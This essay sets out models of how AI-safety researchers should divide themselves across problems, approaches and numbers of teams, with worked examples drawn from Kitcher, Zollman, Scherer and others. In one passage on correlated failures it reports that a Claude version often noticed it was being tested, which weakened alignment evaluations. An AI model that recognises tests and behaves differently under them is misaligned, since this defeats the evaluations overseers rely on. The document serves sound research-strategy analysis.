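# Division of labour among AI-safety researchers: when to spread out, and how many teams one problem needs

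## The question and the terms needed to ask it

The division of labour among AI-safety researchers is how the people trying to make artificial intelligence safe distribute themselves across problems, and across rival methods for each problem. Philosophers and economists asked about the same thing in science at large long before AI safety was a field. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, named the subject and posed its central puzzle, which is that researchers who each choose sensibly can leave their field badly arranged. If every chemist picks the method most likely to work, for example, nobody tries the other method, which may be the one that works.

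Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that nobody knows what advanced AI systems will look like, so research teams should start from different assumptions to make it more likely that at least some of them will be right. Whether this is good advice depends on what a field wants from its researchers and on several facts about how research works.

### Who the researchers are

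The boundaries of the field are loose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) covers technical research that aims to make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Its more than 100 contributors work at AI companies, government safety institutes, universities and civil-society groups. Arb Research's yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, has a narrower scope: technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects on the world. Both documents leave out policy research, which many people in the field would include. When McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI-safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety*, governance was among the three research directions that excited them most.

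Including governance, researchers choose between roughly five kinds of work. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, for instance by teaching a model human preferences or finding ways to supervise work that people cannot easily check. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model, often by reverse-engineering a neural network's computations. Evaluation researchers test what a model can do and what it tends to do, such as whether it can help with a cyberattack or whether it deceives its users. Governance researchers work on the laws, standards and institutions under which companies build and release AI. Work close to capabilities is safety research that also makes AI systems more powerful or useful. Research on the reliability of AI agents is an example, since a more reliable agent is both safer and easier to sell.

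These kinds of work overlap, and their shares change over time. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025.

### Problems, approaches and teams

People who argue about how to allocate researchers often treat three questions as one: which problems to work on, which approach to take to a given problem, and how many teams should take the same approach.

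Suppose the problem is how to detect deception in a language model. Researchers can look for signs of lying in the model's internal activity, read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, or put it in situations that tempt it to deceive and watch what it does. Each of these approaches could have one team or fifteen. A complaint that "too many people work on deception" might mean that the field has picked the wrong problem, that everyone is using one approach to the right problem, or that a good approach has more teams than it can use. The field should move people to another problem in the first case, but may only need to move them to another approach in the other two.

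The counts people cite tend to be relevant to only one of the questions. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 research agendas that bear on the difficulty of specifying human values and six that bear on corrigibility, meaning a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. These figures count approaches and don't show how many people work on each. The *Shallow Review* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on a single approach, in which companies adjust a model by repeatedly optimising its output, with the caveat that this holds only "in some sense".

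Researchers also disagree about where a problem ends and an approach begins. Evan Hubinger, one of the experts McLean interviewed, argued that interpretability is the only way to rule out deception completely. Anyone who believes that only has to decide how many teams should work on interpretability, while someone who trusts behavioural tests more will see two approaches to choose between.

The theoretical literature splits in a similar way. Kitcher mostly took the problem as given and asked how to distribute people between two methods. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) asked when scientists will drop their usual work to join a race for one important problem. Applying a result about one of these choices to the other requires an argument.

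### Three yardsticks of efficiency

A field needs a measure to judge whether one way of dividing its researchers is better than another. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, names three possible measures: the highest probability of finding the answer, the shortest time, or the least cost.

The first measure is the probability of a solution by a deadline, since a probability without a date means little. The second is the expected time to a solution, which is the average of the possible waiting times, weighted by their probabilities. In the model of Bergstrom and colleagues, where the efforts of different scientists add up, doubling the total effort on a problem halves the expected time.

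The third yardstick is the value of the solution minus its opportunity cost, which is the value of the work a team gives up by choosing this problem. A team that spends two years on detecting deception, for example, cannot spend those years on securing a model against theft. This is the only one of the three yardsticks by which adding people to a problem can be a mistake even when they would help solve it.

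An invented example shows how different yardsticks can favour different divisions of labour. A field has ten researchers and one urgent problem. A dependable approach is certain to solve the problem after 40 researcher-years of work, so ten people would finish in four years and five people in eight. There is also a risky shortcut, which takes five people one year and has a 50% chance of working. In the first division, all ten researchers take the dependable approach. In the second, five try the shortcut while the other five carry on with their present work. If the shortcut fails, the five who tried it switch to the dependable approach and finish in year nine. The solution is worth 100 units whenever it arrives, and a researcher-year spent on other work is worth 1.

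| Yardstick | Ten on the dependable approach | Five, trying the shortcut first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a solution within 3 years | 0% | 50% |
| Chance of a solution within 5 years | 100% | 50% |
| Expected time to a solution | 4 years | 5 years |
| Value net of opportunity cost | 100 − 40 = 60 | 100 − 25 = 75 |

The ten-person division is faster on average but has no chance of meeting a three-year deadline. The five-person division has the higher net value because it uses an average of 25 researcher-years, compared with 40 for the ten-person division. This ranking reverses if each year of waiting reduces net value by more than 15 units.

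The deadline yardstick is appealing in AI safety because a method for keeping control of a dangerous system is of little use after someone has lost control of it. But nobody knows when the deadline will come. In the example, a field that thought three years and five years equally likely would have a 50% chance with either division. The field might also try to delay the deadline. Ben Cottier, another of the experts in McLean's interviews, wanted more time so that researchers could try enough approaches to find one that works.

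### Social optimum and equilibrium

The social optimum is the division of researchers that scores best on the measure the field has chosen. An equilibrium is a division in which no researcher would gain by switching, given where the others are. Because researchers judge that gain by their own rewards, an equilibrium can score badly on the field's measure.

In an example from Bergstrom and colleagues, three scholars can race to decode symbols from an Australian cave. The first to succeed wins 20. Everyone who enters pays 4 to start and also gives up some ordinary research. Alice has 10 units of "scientific capital" (skill, staff, money), Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Bob gains a net 1 on average, while Carol would lose about 0.8 on average by joining them. So Bob stays in, Carol stays out, and this division is an equilibrium. Alice and Carol racing without Bob would also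 be an equilibrium, which suggests that the outcome can depend on who happens to move first.

Neither is necessarily the optimum. Suppose the prize equals the solution's value to society, and society loses nothing by waiting. With the same numbers, the net value is 11 if Alice works alone and 7 if Bob joins her, the difference being Bob's starting cost. He enters anyway because he may win the prize instead of Alice, and he ignores her loss. His entry cuts the expected wait from a half to a third of a unit of time. If society loses more than 24 for each unit of time it waits, that saving exceeds his starting cost, and it is better for him to enter.

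### The argument for spreading out

Marginal value is what one more researcher or team adds, given those already at work. It is easy to confuse with how promising an approach is. Suppose twenty people on a popular approach have a 60% chance of success between them, and a newcomer would raise it to 61%. Three people on an obscure approach have a 10% chance, and the newcomer would raise it to 13%. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 64% before she chooses. It rises to 64.9% if she joins the popular approach and 65.2% if she joins the obscure one, so she should join the obscure one even though it is much less likely to succeed.

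The argument for spreading out generalises from cases like hers. It applies to any line of work, whether a problem or an approach to one, and it has four premises:

1. Extra people on one line add less and less.
2. Different lines do not all fail together.
3. The field has enough people to give each line a fair trial.
4. People can do useful work on the lines they are moved to.

If all four hold, a field that has crowded into one line of research can do better by moving some of its people to others, and it should keep moving them until one more person would add about as much on any line. The lines need not be equally promising. Krakovna made this point about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for abstract theoretical work. She wrote that its research was controversial but useful to the field as a whole, because it rested on a combination of assumptions that nobody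 else was exploring.

The comparison with an investment portfolio can mislead. An investor usually diversifies to avoid large swings, and accepts a somewhat lower average return in exchange. The argument for spreading researchers out is that it raises the chance of success, so it applies even to people who don't mind risk. If any of the argument's premises is false, spreading out may lower that chance.

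The premise about diminishing additions fails when a line needs a critical mass. Kitcher allowed for methods whose chance of success climbs slowly with the first few workers, quickly once enough have gathered, and slowly again near the limit. On the steep part of that curve each newcomer adds more than the last, so two half-staffed lines can be worth less than a single full one. The extreme case is a safety method that protects nobody until every piece of it works. (Crowding can also do outright harm. Stephen Stich suggested to Kitcher the case of a method that involves watching sensitive animals, where a crowd of observers would disturb the behaviour they had come to see. An extra person then has negative marginal value, and the case for spreading only gets stronger.)

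The second premise would be false if attempts were correlated, meaning that they tend to fail together because they share an assumption, a method or a model. Two approaches that each have a 50% chance of success give a 75% chance of at least one success if they are independent, but only 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Shared assumptions are easy to find in AI safety. Seven of the experts whom McLean interviewed expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's large language models, and four leaned towards something quite different. If the four are right, many projects that study present models could lose much of their value at once. Evaluations can also fail together. According to Casper and colleagues, the testing group Apollo Research found that the output of one version of Claude often mentioned being tested, and concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable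 evidence of the model's alignment. A model that can detect tests can undermine the work of many evaluation teams at once, even if their tests seem different.

A field can also be too small to spread out. Kitcher found that when methods need a critical mass of researchers, and a single method could absorb the entire workforce before its returns ran out, it is best to put everyone on the more promising one. The AI-safety surveys list dozens of approaches, and a field that staffed them all equally might leave each with too few people to make progress. In Kitcher's treatment of rival theories, a dispute ends only when one theory has overcome its difficulties and the other has failed to, despite having enough people at work on it. If a thinly staffed line of research produces nothing, the field learns very little about whether the idea was good.

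The last premise is about people, whom the simplest models treat as interchangeable. *Diversity, rationality, and the division of cognitive labor* instead supposes that scientists have fixed skills and look for problems that suit them. If that is closer to the truth, someone who has spent five years studying the internals of neural networks may add a good deal to a crowded interpretability project and almost nothing to an understaffed one on liability law. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) examines the practical difficulties of moving scientists from one method to another, and therefore stresses training and recruitment. A field whose experts cannot move can still staff a neglected line of research with newcomers who have not yet specialised, provided it can wait for them to learn.

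## How a field should split between rival approaches

Once a field has chosen a problem, it must decide how many people should take each approach. Kitcher studied the simplest version, in which a planner assigns every researcher to one of two methods to maximize the chance of a solution. In his example, chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, working back from photographs to the arrangement of the atoms, or guess at structures and build toy models of them. A chemist working alone would have a better chance with crystallography.

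### The best division between two methods

Kitcher gives each method a return function, which is the chance that the method succeeds as a function of the number of people using it. For n people, the chance is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's ceiling, meaning its chance of success with unlimited people, and k sets how quickly the chance approaches the ceiling as people join. Each person adds less than the one before.

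The planner has N chemists and puts n of them on crystallography, with ceiling p1. The other N − n build models, with ceiling p2. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the planner can simply add their chances:

p1(1 − e^(−kn)) + p2(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

At the best division, moving a little effort from one method to the other makes no difference, so the marginal values are equal:

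k·p1·e^(−kn) = k·p2·e^(−k(N − n))

Cancelling k and taking logarithms gives ln p1 − kn = ln p2 − kN + kn, and therefore

n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

Somebody should build models if this n is smaller than N, which happens when ln p1 − ln p2 is less than kN. So the case for dividing the field is stronger when the field is large, when methods respond quickly to extra people, and when the two ceilings are close.

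Suppose crystallography has a ceiling of 50% and model-building one of 30%, k is 0.1, and there are 20 chemists. The formula gives 12.6 crystallographers. In whole people, the best split is 13 to 7, which has a 51.5% chance of success, compared with 43.2% if everyone works on crystallography. The twentieth crystallographer would add only 0.7 percentage points, while the first model-builder would add 2.9.

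A smaller field should not divide at all. The first crystallographer adds 4.76 points, the sixth adds 2.89 and the seventh would add 2.61. The first model-builder adds 2.85. So the first six chemists should all do crystallography, and only the seventh should build models. (The formula puts the threshold slightly lower, at 5.1 people, because it allows fractions of a person.)

| Chemists | Best division (crystallography–models) | Chance of success | Chance if all do crystallography |
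|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 8–2 | 33.0% | 31.6% |
| 20 | 13–7 | 51.5% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 28–22 | 73.6% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 53–47 | 79.5% | 50.0% |

Above the threshold, crystallography gets about five more people than model-building whatever the size of the field, so a large field splits almost evenly. This near-even split is a peculiarity of Kitcher's curve and should not be read as advice. In a field of 100, both methods are so near their ceilings that the last person adds about 0.03 points and could probably do more good on another problem.

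The other two conditions matter as much as size. If k were 0.02, so that methods responded five times more slowly, the first 26 chemists should all do crystallography, so a field of 20 should not divide. But if k stays at 0.1, one of the 20 chemists should build models even if the ceiling for model-building is only 8%. Kitcher also allowed for methods that respond at different speeds. If k is 0.3 for model-building and 0.1 for crystallography, the first two chemists should build models, even though that method has the lower ceiling.

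The planner doesn't need to get the numbers exactly right. With 20 chemists, an even split gives 50.6%, less than a percentage point below the best split. A planner who mixes up the two methods and sends 7 people to crystallography and 13 to model-building still gets 47.0%, which beats putting everyone on the better method.

Kitcher assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed. He did so to simplify the algebra, and wrote that the conclusions would be similar without the assumption. If the methods instead succeed or fail independently, dividing the chemists still helps, but by less. The best division of 20 chemists is then 14 to 6, with a 46.1% chance of success. The gain from dividing falls from 8.2 percentage points to 2.9, because some of the model-builders' successes now come when crystallography has also worked. Two methods can usually both succeed, even though two rival theories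 may well exclude each other. For instance, reading a language model's internal activity and testing its behaviour might both detect deception. If the two methods tend to fail together, dividing gains even less.

### When a method needs a critical mass

Kitcher's other return function is for methods that need a critical mass. For n people, the chance of success is

p(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N²

until n reaches kN, and p from then on. Here k has a new meaning. It is the share of the whole field that a method needs to reach its ceiling, so a small k now means that a method needs few people. A method with a quarter of the people it needs has about 16% of its full chance of success. With half of them it has 50%, and with three-quarters 84%.

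Kitcher distinguished three cases. If k is below a half, the field can and should staff both methods fully. If k is between a half and one, the field can fully staff one method but not both. It should still split, giving the better method fewer people than it could use. If k is one or more, the field is too small to spread out, and everyone should work on the better method.

The table shows what this means for 20 chemists, with the same ceilings of 50% and 30%.

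| k | People needed to reach the ceiling | All on crystallography | Even split | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 50% | 80% | at least 8 on each: 80% |
| 0.75 | 15 | 50% | 59.3% | 12–8: 61.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 40% | 20–0: 50% |
| 2 | 40 | 25% | 12.5% | 20–0: 25% |

In the row for 0.75, neither method reaches its ceiling. With 15 people on crystallography and 5 on model-building, the chance of success is 57.8%. Moving three people from crystallography to model-building raises it to 61.3%, because crystallography is so near its ceiling that the last few people add very little, while a newcomer to model-building adds much more.

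The bottom row shows that a field with only half the people one method needs halves its chance of success by dividing evenly. Dividing can become the better choice as the field grows. If each method needs 20 people, a field of 20 should not divide, but a field of 40 should.

A new approach is also hard to start when it needs a critical mass of people. When a method needs eight people, the first model-builder adds only 1.3 points and the fourth adds 5.5, so several people have to move together. This is one reason Kitcher valued laboratory directors who can move a whole group.

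### Believing a theory and working on it

A planner can order a chemist to use the method she thinks is worse, but without a planner she needs her own reason to use it. Kitcher considers distinguishing between believing a theory and pursuing it, which means doing research to extend or apply it. He imagines a day in 1787 when the evidence favours Lavoisier's new chemistry over the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, by 0.51 to 0.49. A chemist could believe in the new chemistry and still spend her career trying to save the phlogiston theory. The community only needs people to differ in what they pursue, so everyone could believe the better-supported theory while some worked on its rival.

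Kitcher thinks this is correct but incomplete. A researcher who only wants true beliefs for herself should also pursue the better-supported theory, he argues, because work that builds on a false theory tends to produce more falsehood. She has a reason to take the weaker theory only if she wants the community to reach the truth and can see that others are already working on the stronger one. Kitcher calls such a researcher altruistically rational. (He also argued that scientists who merely want a prize may spread out for selfish reasons.)

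The forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* objects that the puzzle depends on people committing themselves too early. When two theories stand at 0.51 to 0.49, a sensible chemist would suspend judgement and explore both. She might also like a neglected theory because there is more left to discover about it. Suspending judgement would resolve near ties, but not cases like the 50% and 30% example, where one approach is clearly better and a few people should still work on the other. The attraction of undiscovered things is a better answer, because a researcher who feels it is already attending to her marginal value and will often choose the approach Kitcher's planner would have assigned her.

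One commenter on the post, a chemist by training, pointed out that the rivalry might not have affected anyone's daily work, because supporters of both theories would have designed the same experiments, ones for which the theories predicted different results. The reply was that researchers testing rival explanations of the dinosaurs' extinction do have to look in different places, since evidence of volcanoes and evidence of a meteor lie at different sites. A field only has to decide how to divide its people when different approaches require different work.

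Kitcher's calculation for rival theories has a further assumption in it. Suppose that one of two theories is true, with probabilities q1 and q2. A field that puts everyone on the true theory scores u, and a field that puts everyone on the false one scores −u. A field that divides scores a smaller amount v if it settles the dispute and zero if it doesn't. Let p be the chance that the true theory overcomes its difficulties when enough people work on it. If both theories have enough people, dividing is better when

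p·v > (q1 − q2)·u

With odds of 0.51 to 0.49, and v equal to half of u, the field should divide if p is above 4%. This threshold is so low mainly because a field that backs the false theory gets a negative score. If it scored zero instead, the condition would become p·v > q1·u. With the same numbers p would have to exceed 100%, so the field should never divide. The negative score is reasonable when people will act on the false theory and do damage, for example by releasing an AI system that the theory wrongly implies is safe. If the only loss is the researchers' time, backing the likelier theory can be the better choice even when the evidence is almost evenly balanced.

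### When nobody knows the odds

So far this section has assumed that everyone knows the ceilings, the curves and where everyone else is working. It isn't even clear what the ceilings measure. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, argue that an approach either rests on correct assumptions or does not. Phlogiston chemists, for example, had no chance of working out how chemical reactions happen. On this view, a 30% ceiling describes the odds at which researchers would bet on an approach, and different researchers may accept different odds.

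In one simulation, 500 researchers chose between an easier project and a harder one. Each went where she expected to add the most, given what she could see of her colleagues' choices. The researchers had random positions on a grid of 35 by 35 units, where distance stood for how readily two people communicate. When everyone could see everyone else, they divided well. When they could see no further than 12 units, a majority worked on the easier project, though a good division needed more people on the harder one. When they could see less than 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project. A researcher who sees only a few of the people on the easier project underestimates how many are working on it, so she overestimates what she would add.

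In Muldoon and Weisberg's model, being unsure how hard the projects were did less damage than not knowing where other people worked. Each researcher had her own estimate of how easy each project was, drawn from a bell curve centred on the truth. The true values were 0.02 and 0.03, and even when the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.02, only 7% of the researchers ended up on the wrong project. When one project was much easier than the other, the figure was nearly 12%. The damage was small partly because the researchers' errors pointed in different directions. A field whose members all overrated the same approach would do worse.

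### Searching a landscape of approaches

Researchers also have to discover which approaches exist. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, modelled a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is one approach, a combination of research question, instruments, analysis and background theory. Similar approaches are next to each other. A square's height is the significance of what its approach would reveal. The grid is flat except for two hills. Researchers start on the flat ground and know only about the squares near them.

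The simulated researchers came in three types. Controls ignored everyone else and tried to climb. Followers looked at the eight squares around them and preferred higher squares that someone had already visited. Mavericks preferred squares that nobody had visited.

The mavericks did far better than the others. Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, taking 80 steps on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but took 6,075 steps on average, and ten followers never found both. A group of 400 mavericks explored 90% of the squares on the hills within 200 steps, whereas 400 followers explored only 17% in 1,000. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share explored to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that the mavericks had led some of the followers to better ground. They recommended a community of many followers and a few mavericks, but this also assumed that mavericks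 cost more, which was not part of the simulation.

Much of this came from mistakes in the program. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the original code and found that followers moved to a visited square if it was at least as high as their own, when it should have been strictly higher. On flat ground, a lone follower stepped onto a new square, stepped back because the square it had just left was visited and equally high, and went back and forth between the two for the rest of the run. The controls had a different fault. They stood still 98% of the time on flat ground.

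Alexander and colleagues ran the simulation again with the rules as Weisberg and Muldoon had intended them.

| Ten researchers | Found both peaks, original | Average steps, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | none succeeded | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

After the correction, the controls, researchers who ignored each other, were the most reliable. In 200 steps, 200 controls also explored 84% of the hills, compared with 51% for 200 mavericks and 29% for 200 followers.

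Followers also no longer benefited from mixing with mavericks. Alexander and colleagues counted the discoveries of followers and mavericks separately. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the hills alone and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. All of the improvement in the mixed groups came from the mavericks' own discoveries. In the original simulation, mavericks had helped followers by offsetting the effects of a programming error.

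This does not refute the case for spreading out. Alexander and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which people work on different projects, from cognitive diversity, in which people choose their projects in different ways, though both are called the division of cognitive labour. Their corrections undermine the simulation's evidence for diversity, but a field can coordinate well even if everybody chooses in the same way. They showed this with a "swarm" of identical researchers who steered away from any colleague who came too close. A hundred of them found both peaks in a median of 37 steps, compared with 54 for mavericks and 41 for controls. The comparison slightly favours the swarm, because its members had a small chance of guessing the direction of the nearest peak whenever they were on a hill.

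On smooth hills, it helps to know where a colleague has succeeded, because approaches similar to a good one are also good. Alexander and colleagues also tried landscapes in which an approach is a long list of yes-or-no choices and the value of each choice depends on several others. When those dependencies were random, copying a colleague's successful change made no difference to how well the group did, because a change that helps one researcher may do nothing for another whose other choices are different. When similar approaches had similar values, copying helped a great deal. In one such setting, it cut the average time for a run from 995 steps to 253. Whether researchers should follow each other's successes therefore depends on the shape of the landscape, which they can't see before they have explored it.

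Thoma found a different fault in the 2009 model. Its followers often repeat others' finished work, for which the model gives no credit, so they are bound to look bad. Few real scientists set out just to duplicate a result. In a draft called *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (Thoma, 2013), she replaced the model's two types with explorers, who try to work as far from others as they can, and extractors, who look for something new right beside the best existing discovery.

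When Thoma's simulated researchers could see and move only to adjacent squares, a group made up entirely of explorers did best for most of the run. After 50 steps, 40 explorers had found 14.9% of everything of significance on the landscape, an equal mix of explorers and extractors had found 8.3%, and 40 extractors had found 1.4%. The mix caught up only at around 250 steps, when researchers had made most of the discoveries. When they could see and move two squares away, the best group had 70% explorers after 100 steps and only 30% after 300. With a range of three squares or more, some mixed group beat both pure groups at every point she checked.

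An explorer's discovery is useful to an extractor only if the extractor hears about it and can work on it. In the later version of the work, *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Thoma (2014) therefore concludes that dividing labour between the two types does not help when scientists are too inflexible in choosing topics and too ignorant of work unlike their own. This fits the point about fixed skills. If interpretability researchers cannot follow a promising result in another area, the people who found it will have to develop it themselves. Thoma's result answers Weisberg and Muldoon's model but not the doubts about rugged landscapes, because her landscape also has two smooth hills.

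### When sharing results ends the search too soon

In all of these landscape models, a researcher learns an approach's true value from a single visit, but real experiments can mislead. Alexander and colleagues note that mavericks might do badly if researchers sometimes misjudged an approach, because a maverick would then stay away from a peak that someone had wrongly judged to be poor.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this danger in a different kind of model. As Weisberg describes it, a group of scientists is trying to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether acid or bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Their experiments give noisy results, and each scientist updates her beliefs on her own data and that of the colleagues she is in touch with. Some groups form a ring, in which each scientist hears from only two others, while in other groups everyone hears from everyone. Zollman ran each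 arrangement 10,000 times and found that the rings settled on the truth more often. Among groups of ten that reached the truth, though, the fully connected ones got there about five times faster.

A group can stop learning about an approach if everyone drops it after some unlucky results, because nobody then produces the data that would show they were wrong. Slower communication keeps some people working on it for longer. This gives the field transient diversity, a disagreement that lasts long enough for better evidence to come in and then fades.

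An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An established approach works in half of all trials. A new one works in 60%, but nobody knows this yet. Ten researchers each try the new approach five times, and a researcher abandons it if fewer than half of the trials she knows about succeeded.

Pooling results makes each researcher more likely to be right, but it also raises the chance that all ten are wrong at once. If they pool, they have 50 trials to judge by, and there is about a 6% chance that fewer than 25 succeed, in which case all ten give up and the field loses the better approach. If they keep their results to themselves, each has a 32% chance of giving up, so about three of them probably will, but the chance that all ten do is around one in 100,000.

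The danger depends heavily on how many trials researchers run and how well the new approach works. If each researcher runs 20 trials instead of five, the chance that a pooling field abandons the new approach falls to about 0.2%, and there is little reason to put up with slower communication. If the new approach works in only 52% of trials, a field that pools 50 results abandons it about a third of the time, but loses very little by doing so, provided the approach would never have improved. So transient diversity is most valuable when evidence is scarce and noisy and the neglected approach could turn out to be much better than its early results suggest.

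The simplicity of Zollman's model also limits its use as advice. Weisberg points out that the hypotheses and the lines of communication are fixed from the start, and that the scientists differ only in whom they hear from. A real field can protect an approach without hiding anyone's results. In the example, if two of the ten researchers agree beforehand to keep testing the new approach whatever the first results are, the other eight can share all their results, abandon the approach, and still learn if the early results were bad luck.

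## How many teams one problem deserves

Kitcher's planner assigns a fixed number of researchers to a single problem. In a field with many problems, a team working on one is unavailable for the others, so the planner also has to know when to stop adding teams to any one problem.

### The planner's rule

Suppose that every team working on a problem has the same chance p of solving it, that the teams succeed or fail independently, and that one solution is enough. The nth team makes a difference only if the n − 1 teams before it all fail, which has a probability of (1 − p)^(n−1), and if it then succeeds itself. So it raises the chance of a solution by

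p(1 − p)^(n−1)

If a solution is worth V and a team's opportunity cost is c, the planner should keep adding teams for as long as

p(1 − p)^(n−1)·V ≥ c

Scherer (1966) gave this rule in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* for engineering projects in which many technical approaches might work but none is likely to.

For example, let p be 20%, V be 100 and c be 5.

| Teams | Value added by the last team | Chance of a solution | Value net of opportunity cost |
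|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 36% | 26.0 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 49% | 33.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 59% | 39.0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 67% | 42.2 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 74% | 43.8 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 79% | 44.0 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 83% | 43.2 |

The planner should fund seven teams, which together have a 79% chance of success. An eighth would add 4.2 units of value here but could add 5 elsewhere. Any number from five to nine comes within 2.5 units of the best net value, so a small error in the number of teams matters little.

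Nobody can know beforehand which of the seven teams to leave out. There is a 42% chance that at least two of them succeed, and funding all seven can then look wasteful because the field has funded the same answer more than once.

### When attempts fail together

Teams working on the same problem rarely have independent chances of success. Suppose several teams are trying to detect deception by reading a language model's internal activity. They all assume that deception leaves a recognisable trace there, and there is a 50% chance that they are right. If they are right, each team has a 40% chance of success, and if they are wrong, they all fail.

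A single team still has a 20% chance, as before. But the nth team now adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6^(n−1) to the chance of success, so with V at 100 the first four teams add 20, 12, 7.2 and 4.3 in expected value. Only the first three are worth having, and together they have a 39% chance of success. Adding more teams can't raise that chance above 50%.

A planner who wrongly assumed these teams were independent would fund seven and expect a 79% chance of success. The true chance would be 49%, and the net value would be 13.6, compared with 24.2 for three teams. A correlation of only 0.25 between any two teams is enough to make this difference, on a scale where 1 means that they always succeed or fail together.

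The formula for the shared approach is another form of Kitcher's first return function. Its ceiling is the chance that the approach can work at all, which fits Muldoon and Weisberg's interpretation of the ceiling. Its k depends on how likely each team is to succeed if the approach can work.

When the planner stops at three teams on one approach, a fourth may still belong on the same problem. Suppose a second approach has the same odds, and its central assumption is independent of the first's. A fourth team would add 12.2 percentage points to the chance of success there, compared with 4.3 on the original approach. If the planner can divide all four teams freely, the best arrangement is two on each approach, with a 54% chance of success. With seven such approaches, each with its own independent assumption, the planner could put one team on each and be back at seven teams and a 79% chance.

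Teams can also become correlated when they share an employer. Scherer observed that when one organisation runs several approaches, they all tend to follow a fairly narrow line that its leading scientists favour. His example was the US Air Force's early preference for one way of protecting missile warheads from heat as they re-enter the atmosphere. Teams of AI agents that are all copies of one model could have the same problem.

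### How the answer moves

Only the ratio of V to c matters, so doubling the value of a solution has the same effect as halving the cost of a team.

| | Independent teams | Chance of success | Teams sharing an approach | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = 50, or c = 10 | 4 | 59% | 2 | 32% |
| V = 100, c = 5 | 7 | 79% | 3 | 39% |
| V = 200, or c = 2.5 | 10 | 89% | 5 | 46% |
| V = 1,000, or c = 0.5 | 17 | 98% | 8 | 49% |

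A problem with ten times the value V deserves more teams, but far fewer than ten times as many. Each doubling of V adds about three independent teams. This is a useful check on arguments that huge stakes justify a huge number of teams. If the teams share an approach, a tenfold rise in V justifies only five more, which together raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points.

As p rises, the best number of teams first rises and then falls. With V at 100 and c at 5, the planner should fund no independent teams if each has a 4% chance of success, seven at 10%, four at 50%, and one at 95%. Extra teams add little on a nearly hopeless problem because they will probably fail too, and little on an easy one because an earlier team will probably have solved it.

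Ding and Eliashberg (2002), in *Structuring the New Product Development Pipeline*, derived a formula for the best number when fractions of a team are possible:

n = ln(−c / (V·ln(1 − p))) / ln(1 − p)

In the seven-team example it gives 6.7. They also proved that a second attempt is never worthwhile if one attempt costs more than a quarter of the value of success. A second team adds only p(1 − p)V, and p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter.

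They applied a multi-stage version of their model to HIV vaccines. Each candidate had to pass three phases of clinical trials, with estimated chances of 75%, 48% and 63%, at a cost of $2 million, $4 million and $13 million. They calculated that a drug company expecting $130 million from a successful vaccine should start with five candidates. Companies at the time rarely pursued more than three. For a public planner, who valued success at $113.5 billion based on the national cost of treating HIV, the recommended number was 34. The public value was almost 900 times the private one, but the recommended number of candidates was only about seven times as high.

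The public planner would not take all 34 candidates to the end. The model has 25 places in the second phase and nine in the third, because early trials are cheap and late ones are expensive. An AI-safety funder could similarly pay for many short pilot projects and expand a few of them.

The model's weak point is its assumption that candidates succeed or fail independently. Ding and Eliashberg calculated that the public planner's 34 candidates would have a 99.97% chance of producing a vaccine. Twenty years later, regulators had still not licensed one. Nobody ran the recommended programme, so this does not directly test the model. But near-certainty is hard to believe when every candidate has to work against the same fast-mutating virus. If there were a 10% chance that no candidate of the kinds then known could work, the chance of success could not have exceeded 90%, however many were tried.

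### All at once or one after another

The planner's rule assumes that all the teams start together. The alternative is to fund one team, see whether it succeeds, and fund the next only if it fails. Scherer compared the two for ten attempts, each with a 20% chance of success. Either way, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, but the parallel attempts take one period and the sequential ones take up to ten.

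Sequential attempts are cheaper because an early success makes the later ones unnecessary. In the seven-team example, funding the teams one at a time would use about four of them on average, cutting the cost from 35 to about 20 with the same 79% chance of success. A planner with unlimited time should keep funding attempts until one succeeds, because each new attempt has an expected value of 20 and costs 5 however many have failed. That takes five attempts on average and has a net value of 75, compared with 44 for seven teams at once, if waiting does no harm.

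When teams share an approach, each failure is also evidence that the approach cannot work. In the deception example, the chance that it can work at all drops from 50% to 37.5% after one team fails, and to 11.5% after four. A fifth team would have less than a 5% chance of success, so the planner should stop after four. If the teams work in parallel, the planner funds every team before seeing any results.

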